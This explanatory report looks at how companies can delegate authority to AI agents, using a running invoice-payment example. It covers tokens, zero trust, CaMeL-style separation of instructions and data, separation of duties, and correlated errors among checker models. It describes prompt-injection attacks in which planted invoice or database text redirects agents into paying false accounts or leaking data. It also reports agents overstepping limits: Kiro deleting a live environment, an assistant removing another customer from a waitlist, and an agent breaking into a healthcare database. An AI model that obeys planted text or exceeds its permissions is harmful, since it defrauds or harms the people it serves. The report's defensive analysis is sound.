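Suppose the invoice agent gives scanned invoices to a sub-agent that specialises in reading them. The sub-agent has to open an invoice but never enters one, so its token should permit less and expire sooner:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "sub": "clerk",
  "scope": "invoice:read",
  "exp": 1796637900,
  "act": {
    "sub": "scan-reader",
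    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the previous actor. Under the standard, the payment system must base its access decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. If the company wants to block requests that have passed through a particular agent, the authorisation server must do this before it issues the token.

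The second token is narrower because the server restricted it. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting tokens' scope and lifetime to protect against abuse, but leave the policy to each organisation, so authority can easily grow along the chain. The invoice agent might pass on its own token, which would let the sub-agent enter invoices as well as read them, while the log would still show the invoice agent's name. Or the sub-agent might use a standing account with wider permissions, which would make it another confused deputy.

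A single token can also give an agent more authority than it needs. Suppose an agent needs to read the supplier file and write to the invoice form. If it requests one token with "read" and "write" permissions for both systems, the standard applies both permissions to both systems. The agent can then change the supplier file, including the bank details that other software would use to check its work. Using a separate token for each system would avoid this.

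Information can spread to agents that shouldn't have it even when every token is correct. In an example from an O'Reilly article, a finance assistant that is allowed to read customer transactions asks another agent to summarise them. The second agent then has the customer records, although no one gave it permission to see them. The article calls this a "ghost permission" and advises companies to check, for every handover between agents, whether someone explicitly granted the access. Its author is developing a protocol for this problem and so has an interest in presenting it as serious, but the flaw is easy to see without the protocol.

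Revoking access is harder in a chain because the standard treats each exchange as a single event and does not closely link the new token to the old one. If the clerk cancels her original token, the sub-agent's token may keep working unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on. Short token lifetimes limit this problem. In the standard's examples, new tokens last a minute or an hour.

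Some newer designs prevent a token from gaining permissions after it is issued. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes tokens to which each party in the chain can add restrictions, such as read-only access to one project folder. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that cryptography can prevent later delegations from expanding the permissions granted, but that a language model may choose the initial scope. If the model requests too broad a scope and the server grants it, the token is too broad from the start, and the cryptography only prevents it from becoming broader.

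### Two proposals for delegating to agents

South and colleagues propose that the user sign the delegation itself. Their design has one token for the user, one for the agent and a third for the delegation. The user first registers the agent with an identity provider, the service that confirms who people are when they log in. The agent's token can describe its abilities and limits, which would have helped the telemedicine site. The user then signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets an expiry time or a way to revoke it. It can also include a summary of the agent's goal and an address for audit records. A service that receives the agent's request can check that the agent is real, that this user authorised it, and what the user authorised it to do.

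They also divide the scope into tasks ("draft a financial report") and resources (this folder, that database). They recommend having ordinary software enforce firm limits on resources and adding instructions about tasks as guidance, because resources are easier to list, while open-ended tasks are hard to turn into exact rules. For example, a user might write that the agent may use one project's directories but none of the financial folders. A language model turns this into formal rules, which the user checks before they take effect.

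South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors in the translation, and that long sets of rules are harder to check. They leave it to later work to test how reliably models translate such instructions. The identity provider could also track which services each agent uses. This is a serious drawback for private users but probably a smaller one inside a company, which keeps such logs anyway.

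*Intelligent AI Delegation* treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, under clear roles and limits. An agent that passes on part of its work should give the sub-agent only the permissions that part requires. The paper also suggests separate rules for which permissions an agent may pass on. For example, an agent may be good at reading invoices but poor at judging which other agents should have access to them.

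The paper also proposes a way to supervise a long chain of delegation. If A delegates to B and B to C, A often can't watch C directly, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed report, and A checks how well B does its checking. At set points in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything after it or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. This is meant to keep someone accountable when the person who set the task can't reasonably check every agent. Misunderstandings can also travel down the chain, because current models tend to carry out any request that their safety rules don't forbid, and each agent may pass on a slightly wrong instruction without questioning it. The paper therefore says agents should notice when a permitted request is ambiguous, and then challenge it or ask a person to check.

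Much of this framework is designed for open markets where agents from different firms bid for work, put down deposits and build reputations. Inside one company, the parts about permissions are more useful than the parts about contracts. Accepting liability means little for an invoice agent, which has no money, so the useful option is to stop and ask a person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also finds that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, gives a caller either full use of a tool or none. A company that wants an agent to read a system without changing it has to set that restriction outside MCP.

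### The state of the standards

Companies can already use token exchange, but there is no settled standard for applying it to AI agents. In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked for help with the gaps, including how an agent can prove that it has authority for a specific action and whether its identity should be permanent or last only as long as a task. They also asked how to handle an agent acting "on behalf of" someone, how to connect its identity with a human's when a person has to approve an action, and how to trace an action back to human authorisation so that nobody can plausibly deny it afterwards.

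The comment period ended on 2 April 2026, and NIST received over 600 formal responses. The figure comes from *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a 10 November conference session by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the concept paper. The announcement still describes the resulting project as planned. According to the concept paper, NIST intends to build working examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The first phase covers agents inside organisations and excludes agents from untrusted sources.

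The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has several drafts on the subject. The furthest along is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), whose employers include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and the identity company Okta. It applies existing standards to agents and does not define new protocols. By 9 September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a great deal and may never become a standard.

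Other drafts come from individuals and have no such backing. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards have no consistent way to record who is acting for whom across different kinds of token, so two systems might both support delegation and still be unable to interpret each other's "act" field. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed that the request for a user's permission should identify the agent, but it expired in February 2026. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines a named agent, the user's consent and authority that narrows with each exchange, using existing mechanisms wherever possible. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) adds evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several steps.

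A company that buys an agent product should ask the vendor to show it a log entry. If the entry contains only an employee's name, the product uses impersonation, even if the vendor describes it differently.

### What a valid token leaves open

All these schemes require someone to decide how much authority an agent needs, often before anyone knows what the agent will do. An invoice agent may need only the mailbox and the form on most days, but also need the contract archive when it has to settle a dispute. If the company grants access to everything the agent might ever need, most of that access will go unused but could still be misused. If the agent has to ask for each extra permission, someone has to answer, and South and colleagues warn that people who see too many requests start granting them without proper review. A model could answer instead, but then the company relies on that model's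 judgement.

A company can still set broad limits on an agent's permissions, even though this difficulty makes it hard to fit them exactly to a task. It can't predict every document an invoice agent will need to read, but it can safely assume that the agent won't need the personnel department's medical records or the power to release payments, and it can use resource limits to exclude both in advance. It also makes sense to be stricter about what an agent can change than about what it can read, as long as the company remembers that an agent can leak whatever it reads.

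Tokens also provide little evidence of what a person wanted. As O'Reilly puts it, agents can prove who they are and "still execute actions that no human ever authorized". The sample token shows that the agent had permission to enter invoices for the clerk until 10.15, but not that she wanted this invoice entered. The token would look the same if the agent had misunderstood her or followed an instruction hidden in a supplier's letter. Checking it again at every request, as zero-trust designs do, wouldn't reveal either problem.

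Stating a purpose in the token would help somewhat, because permission to read a report to summarise it for the finance director is different from permission to read it and send figures to an outside charting service. But ordinary software can't easily determine which purpose a step serves, so the stated purpose may be more useful to an auditor afterwards than to the system at the time.

A stronger remedy is to have the person sign the transaction itself. *Provable Authority* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. If the manager signed a mandate for €8,400 to a particular account, the agent couldn't use it to pay a different sum or a different account. Signing every invoice would take up much of the time the agent saves, so a company would probably require signatures only for large payments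 and changes of bank details. The signature would prove only that the manager approved the sum and the account, not that he had compared them with the invoice.

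## Zero trust and what it cannot check

Organisations used to check people and programs mainly at the edge of their network. Anyone who got past the edge, including an intruder, could reach many systems inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guide for people who design company networks, compares this to an airport boarding area, where everyone counts as trusted because they all passed the same checkpoint. *Zero trust* is a security design that checks every request for access, even if it comes from inside the network, because an attacker may already be there.

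Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets of zero trust, which they describe as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect. The organisation secures all communication, even within its own network. It grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege the task needs. Access depends on the requester's role and on circumstances such as the time and the state of the device. The organisation monitors the security of every device, repeats its checks during the work, and uses what it learns to improve its access rules.

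Zero trust relies mainly on two components. The *policy decision point* decides whether to grant a request. The *policy enforcement point* is a gateway in front of the resource that lets requests through or stops them. The gateway should be as close to the resource as possible, because it has no control over what happens behind it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent update the supplier file. An email arrives about a supplier's bank account, and the agent asks to change that supplier's bank details.

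1. The gateway in front of the supplier file holds the request and forwards it to the decision point.
2. The decision point's *policy engine* compares the request with the company's rules and with what it knows about the agent, the device and current threats.
3. If the engine grants the request, it logs the decision. A second part of the decision point, the *policy administrator*, then issues a credential for this session and tells the gateway to open the connection.
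4. The agent makes the change. The gateway closes the connection when the work is finished, the time runs out or an alert comes in.

With invented values, the checks in step 2 might look like this:

| Check | What the software compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The names in the delegation token with the company's register | Genuine. The invoice agent is acting for the clerk. |
| Device | The server running the agent with the inventory of company machines | Known, with current security updates. |
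| Scope | The requested change with the token's permissions | The token allows changes to bank details. |
| Time | The clock with the token's expiry and the agent's usual hours | Monday, 10.05. The token expires at 10.15. |
| Risk score | All of the above and the agent's recent behaviour with the threshold for the supplier file | Confidence of 91, against a threshold of 80. |

Rose and colleagues describe two ways to reach a decision. A criteria-based system requires the request to pass every check. A score-based system weighs the checks against each other. In its simplest form, the confidence score is

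C = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where each v is the result of one check and each w is the weight the company gives it. The engine grants the request if C is above the resource's threshold. For bank details, it is probably safer to make identity and scope strict criteria, so that a good score on the device can't make up for a missing permission.

The engine can also compare a request with earlier ones. If a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day opens more than 100, it can raise an alert. It would probably flag an agent that changed forty suppliers' bank details in one night, but a single change on a Monday morning looks like ordinary work.

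The request therefore passes every check, even if the supplier has never changed banks. The agent may have confused the supplier with another of a similar name that sent the email. Or someone posing as the supplier may have put text in an invoice that the agent took for an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists both kinds of cause, along with small errors that build up over a long task. The decision point can't detect any of them from the request, because it compares the request with the company's rules and not with what the clerk wanted or what the supplier did.

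Rose and colleagues described part of this problem in 2020, when they warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker had no permission to perform. They were writing about programs that manage network security, but the warning applies equally to an agent that pays invoices.

### How text borrows authority

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, regards this as the root of the problem. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the text while treating another part purely as material.

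If the company's agent treats a sentence in an invoice as an instruction, the invoice's writer can act with the agent's permissions, and the log shows the agent acting for the clerk. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a similar example in an early warning, *Exercise caution building off LLMs*. A bank customer asks an AI assistant about her spending, and the assistant reads an instruction that a stranger wrote in a payment reference and sends the stranger her money.

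This is a harder version of Hardy's confused deputy to fix. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, and The Record reports the NCSC's view that the usual remedies for a confused deputy don't apply to it either. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to manage prompt injection as a risk that no product can fully remove. It suggests imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the invoice agent, this means asking what a stranger could do with the mailbox, the supplier file and the invoice form.

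### Separating instructions from data

Some defences train the model to ignore planted instructions, and others filter the text before the model reads it. Both lower the risk but do not guarantee that every attack will be stopped. Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of attempts a failure by the standards of security work, because attackers will look for the 1% that get through.

Another approach accepts that planted text will sometimes fool a model and limits what can happen next. In 2023, Willison proposed using two models. A *privileged* model plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a *quarantined* model that has no tools. Text planted in an invoice can't change the plan, but it can change the values the plan uses. If the plan is to pay whatever account the quarantined model finds in the invoice, the planted text can supply a false one.

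CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this weakness. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program, and ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs it. For the clerk's request to enter an invoice, the plan might be:

```
mail    = read_mail("Hartley Ltd, December")
amount  = ask_reader("amount due", mail)
account = ask_reader("account number", mail)
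enter_invoice("Hartley Ltd", amount, account)
```

Here "ask_reader" calls the quarantined model. The interpreter attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Before the plan uses a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy for that tool. If the policy requires account numbers to come from the supplier file, the interpreter finds that this number came from the mail and blocks the last line or asks a person. Planted text could still falsify the amount, but it couldn't add a fifth line to the program.

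The tags follow simple rules when the agent combines information. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the usual ones. A value that draws on both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If z draws on x and y, only people who may read both can read z:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the manager and the finance director may read a contract, while the finance director and the head of personnel may read the salary file. Only the finance director may then read a summary of both. This is one way to settle who may see an answer assembled from several sources, a question Booth and colleagues left open. It is strict, because a summary that barely mentions salaries gets the same restriction as one that lists them all.

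CaMeL is less helpful when a supplier really changes banks. The new account number has to come from outside the company, so a genuine change carries the same untrusted tag as a fraudulent one. The system can stop the agent, but someone still has to phone the supplier on a number already on file. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is honest and doesn't alert the privileged model when it has misunderstood the clerk. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL also doesn't inspect what the agent finally tells people. A misleading sentence in an invoice could still reach the manager in the agent's summary and persuade him to act.

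### What the separation costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with planted attacks and 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security start-up, give CaMeL's completion rate as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59. The rerun connected CaMeL's published code to the benchmark through an adapter. Such details matter a lot because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data, so it needs an exact description of what each tool will return.

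It is therefore hard to give one figure for the loss, but *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) seems too generous when it calls CaMeL's task performance comparable to that of an undefended agent. CaMeL also needs more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that such tracking is still too slow for some uses, though a delay in processing an invoice is usually acceptable.

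Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, think that these comparisons leave out the main benefit of tracking where data came from, which is that agents need fewer human approvals. Tracking can cut task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo if the agent must work alone, but companies rarely let an undefended agent do that. They have it ask a person before each action that matters, and the benchmark doesn't measure that extra work. An agent that tracks its data only has to ask when it can't show that an action follows the rules. On tasks that agents completed, Kolluri and colleagues found that basic tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss in completed tasks. Their own agent, which takes the rules into account when planning, reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier design.

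Some of this saving comes from letting people approve data instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, a person can endorse the email once and the agent will do all ten without asking again. This is efficient if she reads the email carefully, but if she skims it, her one click approves everything in it, including any planted text. The tests used tasks without attacks and assumed that people would approve each action, so they measure the work saved but not how well people judge what they endorse.

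### When agents pass text to each other

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a workflow can be unsafe even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. They built a system in which a coordinating agent directed a database agent and a messaging agent, all three using CaMeL. Someone had planted text in the database. When asked to send a colleague a summary of some job applications, the system did so, but the messaging agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

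The first two agents followed their plans exactly. The problem began when the coordinating agent put the summary inside its instruction to the messaging agent. An agent treats whatever its coordinator sends as its user's words, so the messaging agent trusted the planted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. The same thing could happen in the supplier payment if the sub-agent that reads scanned invoices returned text that the invoice agent passed on as part of an instruction.

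The proposed remedy gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. In tests with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the two channels.

The averages combine very different results. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against the newer GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that better models will make such designs unnecessary, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can adapt. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own automated attack system consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

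Separation seems to reduce task completion less for better models. On a different benchmark of professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding the separate channels lowered the rate for those two models by less than one further point.

Other designs extend the idea. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets an agent that has read untrusted text go on using tools, but software blocks any action that the text isn't allowed to influence. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before the agent does anything. Their software works out every path the plan could take and tests each path against rules in a formal logic. The company could require a call to the supplier before any change of bank details:

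A[¬change U call]

This means that on every path (A), no change happens (¬change) until (U) the call has been made. If the plan lacks that step, the software rejects it and sends it back to the model for repair. The check can catch some misunderstandings as well as attacks, if someone thought to write the rule. It may also reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

### Limiting what one agent combines

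A company that can't rebuild its agents in this way can still limit what each one does. Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. A stranger's text can cause an agent with all three to send out private information.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the following in one session:

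- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes something or communicates externally

Meta's last item is broader than Willison's because it includes any change an agent makes, even inside the company. This matters for payments, where the main danger is a false account number rather than a leak.

The invoice agent has all three. It reads suppliers' mail, can see the supplier file, and fills in the invoice form. The company could split it into a reader, which sees only the mail and returns an amount, an invoice number and a date, and a writer, which sees the supplier file and fills in the form but never reads the mail. The reader should return values in a fixed format, not free text. If it could write sentences that the writer then followed as instructions, the split would recreate the problem that Peters-Gill and colleagues found. A false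 amount could still get through in a fixed format.

The rule is easy to check on a trust map but crude. Meta presents it as a way to avoid the most severe consequences, and an agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits the company's website has no access to private data but could publish something false.

### The six agencies' advice

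On 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, six agencies from five countries released joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* has CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as co-authors. They divide the risks into five classes:

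| Class of risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its work needs, or someone steals its credentials. |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or an outside component gets broad access without review. |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, such as turning off security updates to avoid restarts. |
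| Structural | An error in one agent or tool spreads to others that accept its output as true. |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which step in a chain of agents caused a wrong payment. |

Zero trust helps most with the first two classes. The agencies recommend it for these, with a central decision point that verifies identity and permission for every request. It helps much less with behaviour, because an agent can do the wrong thing with the permissions it should have. For the structural risks, the agencies recommend system-theoretic analysis, which studies how the parts interact.

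The invented example for privilege risks closely resembles the supplier payment. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when it introduces the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the log looks normal because every action is recorded under a trusted name.

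Narrower permissions and a check on each request would have kept the attacker away from the contracts, but might not have stopped a normal-sized payment to an approved supplier whose account details had been altered.

The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They add that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk. The NCSC had earlier reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* that the NCSC's blog had warned that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

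Organisations were already using agents for more than low-risk work when the agencies published this advice. The agencies note in their introduction that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They also recommend human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if everyone kept agents to low-risk work. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar writes that companies' agents often combine all three parts of the trifecta. Sophos sells protection against such risks, and McKerchar's observation doesn't show how many companies use such agents.

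Incidents in 2026 give the agencies' caution some support. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to individuals after an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't undo. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, and that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases of this kind. These cases show that agents can go well beyond their task, but they give little indication of how often an ordinary finance agent does so.

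A company that finds the advice too strict could apply it to actions instead of whole agents. Tallam and Miller propose three tiers. The agent may read open information after a basic check. It needs a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files. Anything irreversible or visible outside the company requires full checks and stronger approval. The invoice agent could then read invoices and prepare entries freely, while a change of bank details would always go to a person. This keeps much of the agent's value and seems a reasonable reading of "low-risk", though Tallam and Miller did not test the tiers with CaMeL.

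### Where the trust goes

Rose and colleagues want zero trust to reduce uncertainty and shrink the areas in which a system takes trust for granted. They accept that some uncertainty will remain, although the name suggests a system in which nobody has to trust anyone. Their own list of threats supports the objection that zero trust mostly moves trust to other parties.

A company using zero trust still has to trust its identity provider. The decision point can only recognise the invoice agent if someone has registered it correctly, and it will accept an impostor with a valid credential. The company also has to trust whoever writes the policies. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can edit the rules may make unapproved changes or mistakes, and recommend logging and auditing every change. The company also depends on the vendor of the decision software, which may keep its scoring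 method secret and be expensive to replace.

Organisations that use AI agents must also trust the model supplier. Kolluri and colleagues assume, as CaMeL does, that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. If a new version of the planning model writes worse plans, the interpreter will still run them as long as they break no rule.

The objection is correct, but moving trust can still be worthwhile. On an old-fashioned network, the company depended on nearly every person and device inside. With zero trust, it depends heavily on a few parties it can name, audit and hold to a contract. But a failure at one of them affects everything, and a decision point that goes offline can stop the whole company's work.

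The company should therefore add these parties to its trust map. For the supplier payment, it would draw one arrow from the treasury to the administrator who writes the rules for the supplier file, and another from the treasury to the service that issues the agent's credentials. The map may also show that one person holds two of these roles. If the analyst who edits the agent's instructions can also edit the rules that check its requests, he could remove both safeguards by himself.

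## Separation of duties when agents do the work

An analyst who can remove two safeguards by himself breaks the rule of separation of duties. Banks and armies followed this rule long before computers, sometimes calling it the "two-man rule". Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), under the name *separation of privilege*. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer because different people can keep the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

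With an AI agent, the accidents and deceptions on that list are more likely than the staff dishonesty that finance departments may see as the rule's main target. An invoice agent has no use for stolen money, but it can misread a number or accept a forged letter as genuine.

Clark and Wilson gave another reason for the rule in 1987, in work on commercial security that *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) builds on. A computer can check that its records agree with each other, but it usually can't tell whether they match the outside world. Companies deal with this indirectly, by dividing a purchase among several people. One might order the goods, another compare the invoice with the order, a third confirm that the goods arrived, and a fourth authorise the payment. A false record then has to get past people who have seen different things. An agent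 that does all the comparing has seen only documents, so it usually can't tell whether they match what happened.

### Counting the people a payment needs

Li and colleagues turned the rule into a condition that software can check. A policy lists the n permissions that a task requires, p₁ to pₙ, and the minimum number of users it should take, k:

ssod({p₁, …, pₙ}, k), where 1 < k ≤ n

The company meets the policy if no k − 1 users together hold all the permissions.

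In the example, a purchase has the four steps above. The policy requires at least three people for the whole purchase, and at least two for ordering and authorising payment. Alice can confirm deliveries and authorise payments, while Bob can place orders and record invoices. Neither can both order and authorise payment, but together they hold all four permissions, so they can complete a purchase without the required third person. A table of duties that nobody may combine would reveal this only if it listed Alice's pair of duties or Bob's.

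For k = 2, the check is quick because software only has to look at each user's permissions in turn. The work grows exponentially with k, but that hardly matters for the small values a payment process needs.

A company can pass this check and still break the rule. If Bob places an order, moves to finance and then authorises the payment, he has done both steps without ever holding both permissions at once. To prevent this, the system has to record who performs each step of an order and stop the same person from performing conflicting steps. Some access software only stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that the user can end the session, start another with the other role and perform the second step. An agent that starts a new session for each task could bypass the restriction in the same way.

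Paying a supplier takes three permissions: to enter the invoice, to approve it and to release the money. When the clerk, the manager and the treasury each held one, a payment required three parties. It still does if an agent enters invoices under its own account, and an auditor who looks only at permissions will find nothing wrong.

Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for the rule suggests also counting how many parties have to fail before money goes to a false account. The treasury doesn't increase this count, because it relies on the manager to check the account number.

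| Arrangement | Parties needed to hold all three permissions | Parties that must fail |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk enters, and the manager opens the invoice | 3: clerk, manager, treasury | 2: clerk, manager |
| The agent enters, and the manager opens the invoice | 3: agent, manager, treasury | 2: agent, manager |
| The agent enters, and the manager reads only its summary | 3: agent, manager, treasury | 1: agent |
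| The agent enters, and also approves under the manager's account | 2: agent, treasury | 1: agent |

In the third arrangement, the summary repeats any error on the form, and the first count does not reflect this. In the fourth, even the permissions have changed, though the log may still show the manager's name next to every approval.

### An agent with its operator's role

An agent that works under someone's role also gets that person's exemptions from review. This was part of the dispute over a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

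The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. A second person normally had to approve such changes, but these engineers didn't need that approval.

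Employees also described another outage, involving Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee told the newspaper the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Amazon's leaders had set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro and were tracking how many employees adopted it.

Amazon disputed much of this in a public reply. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro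 requests authorisation before any action unless users change that setting. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

In both accounts, one engineer's access was enough to cause the outage, which is what matters most for separation of duties. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, and that a narrower role would have prevented it. But an overly broad role is probably more dangerous when an agent uses it. Most engineers would hesitate to delete a live system to fix a fault, even if their role allowed it, while an agent may treat deletion as just another permitted way to reach its goal.

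Kiro's default setting, which requires a person to authorise each action, wouldn't have added an independent approval either. The engineer who starts the agent also authorises its actions, so one person can still make the change alone. The setting does protect against the agent doing something the engineer didn't expect.

Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. In peer review, a colleague examines a change before it takes effect. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a second agent can be the peer, the company needs to know how often both agents would make the same mistake.

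### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Suppose the company adds a second agent to check the first one's invoices, and each misses 5% of false account numbers. A finance director might expect both to miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. That is correct only if their misses are unrelated. If each misses an error with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, then

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

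The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two checkers always miss the same errors. The first part of the formula is the chance that both miss an error by coincidence, and the second part is what their shared weaknesses add. With p = 0.05:

| Correlation r | Both miss | False account numbers that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 120 |
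| 0.5 | 2.6% | about 260 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

At r = 0.5, the second agent still roughly halves the number of errors that get through, but ten times as many get through as the finance director expected.

Language models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, when random choice would have given a third. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model graded others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An agent checking another agent's work could likewise miss errors it would have made itself.

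The 60% figure can't go into the formula as r, because it covers only cases in which both models are already wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r directly for nine models from seven families, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average was 0.39, and pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes, where n is the number of models:

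n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine models whose errors correlate at r = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, though fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was about as accurate as its best member. People share errors too, but Kohli's figures for human annotators suggest they do so much less.

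Newer models are more accurate but not necessarily more independent of one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Google models, so buying the checker from another supplier may add little independence. A larger panel may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

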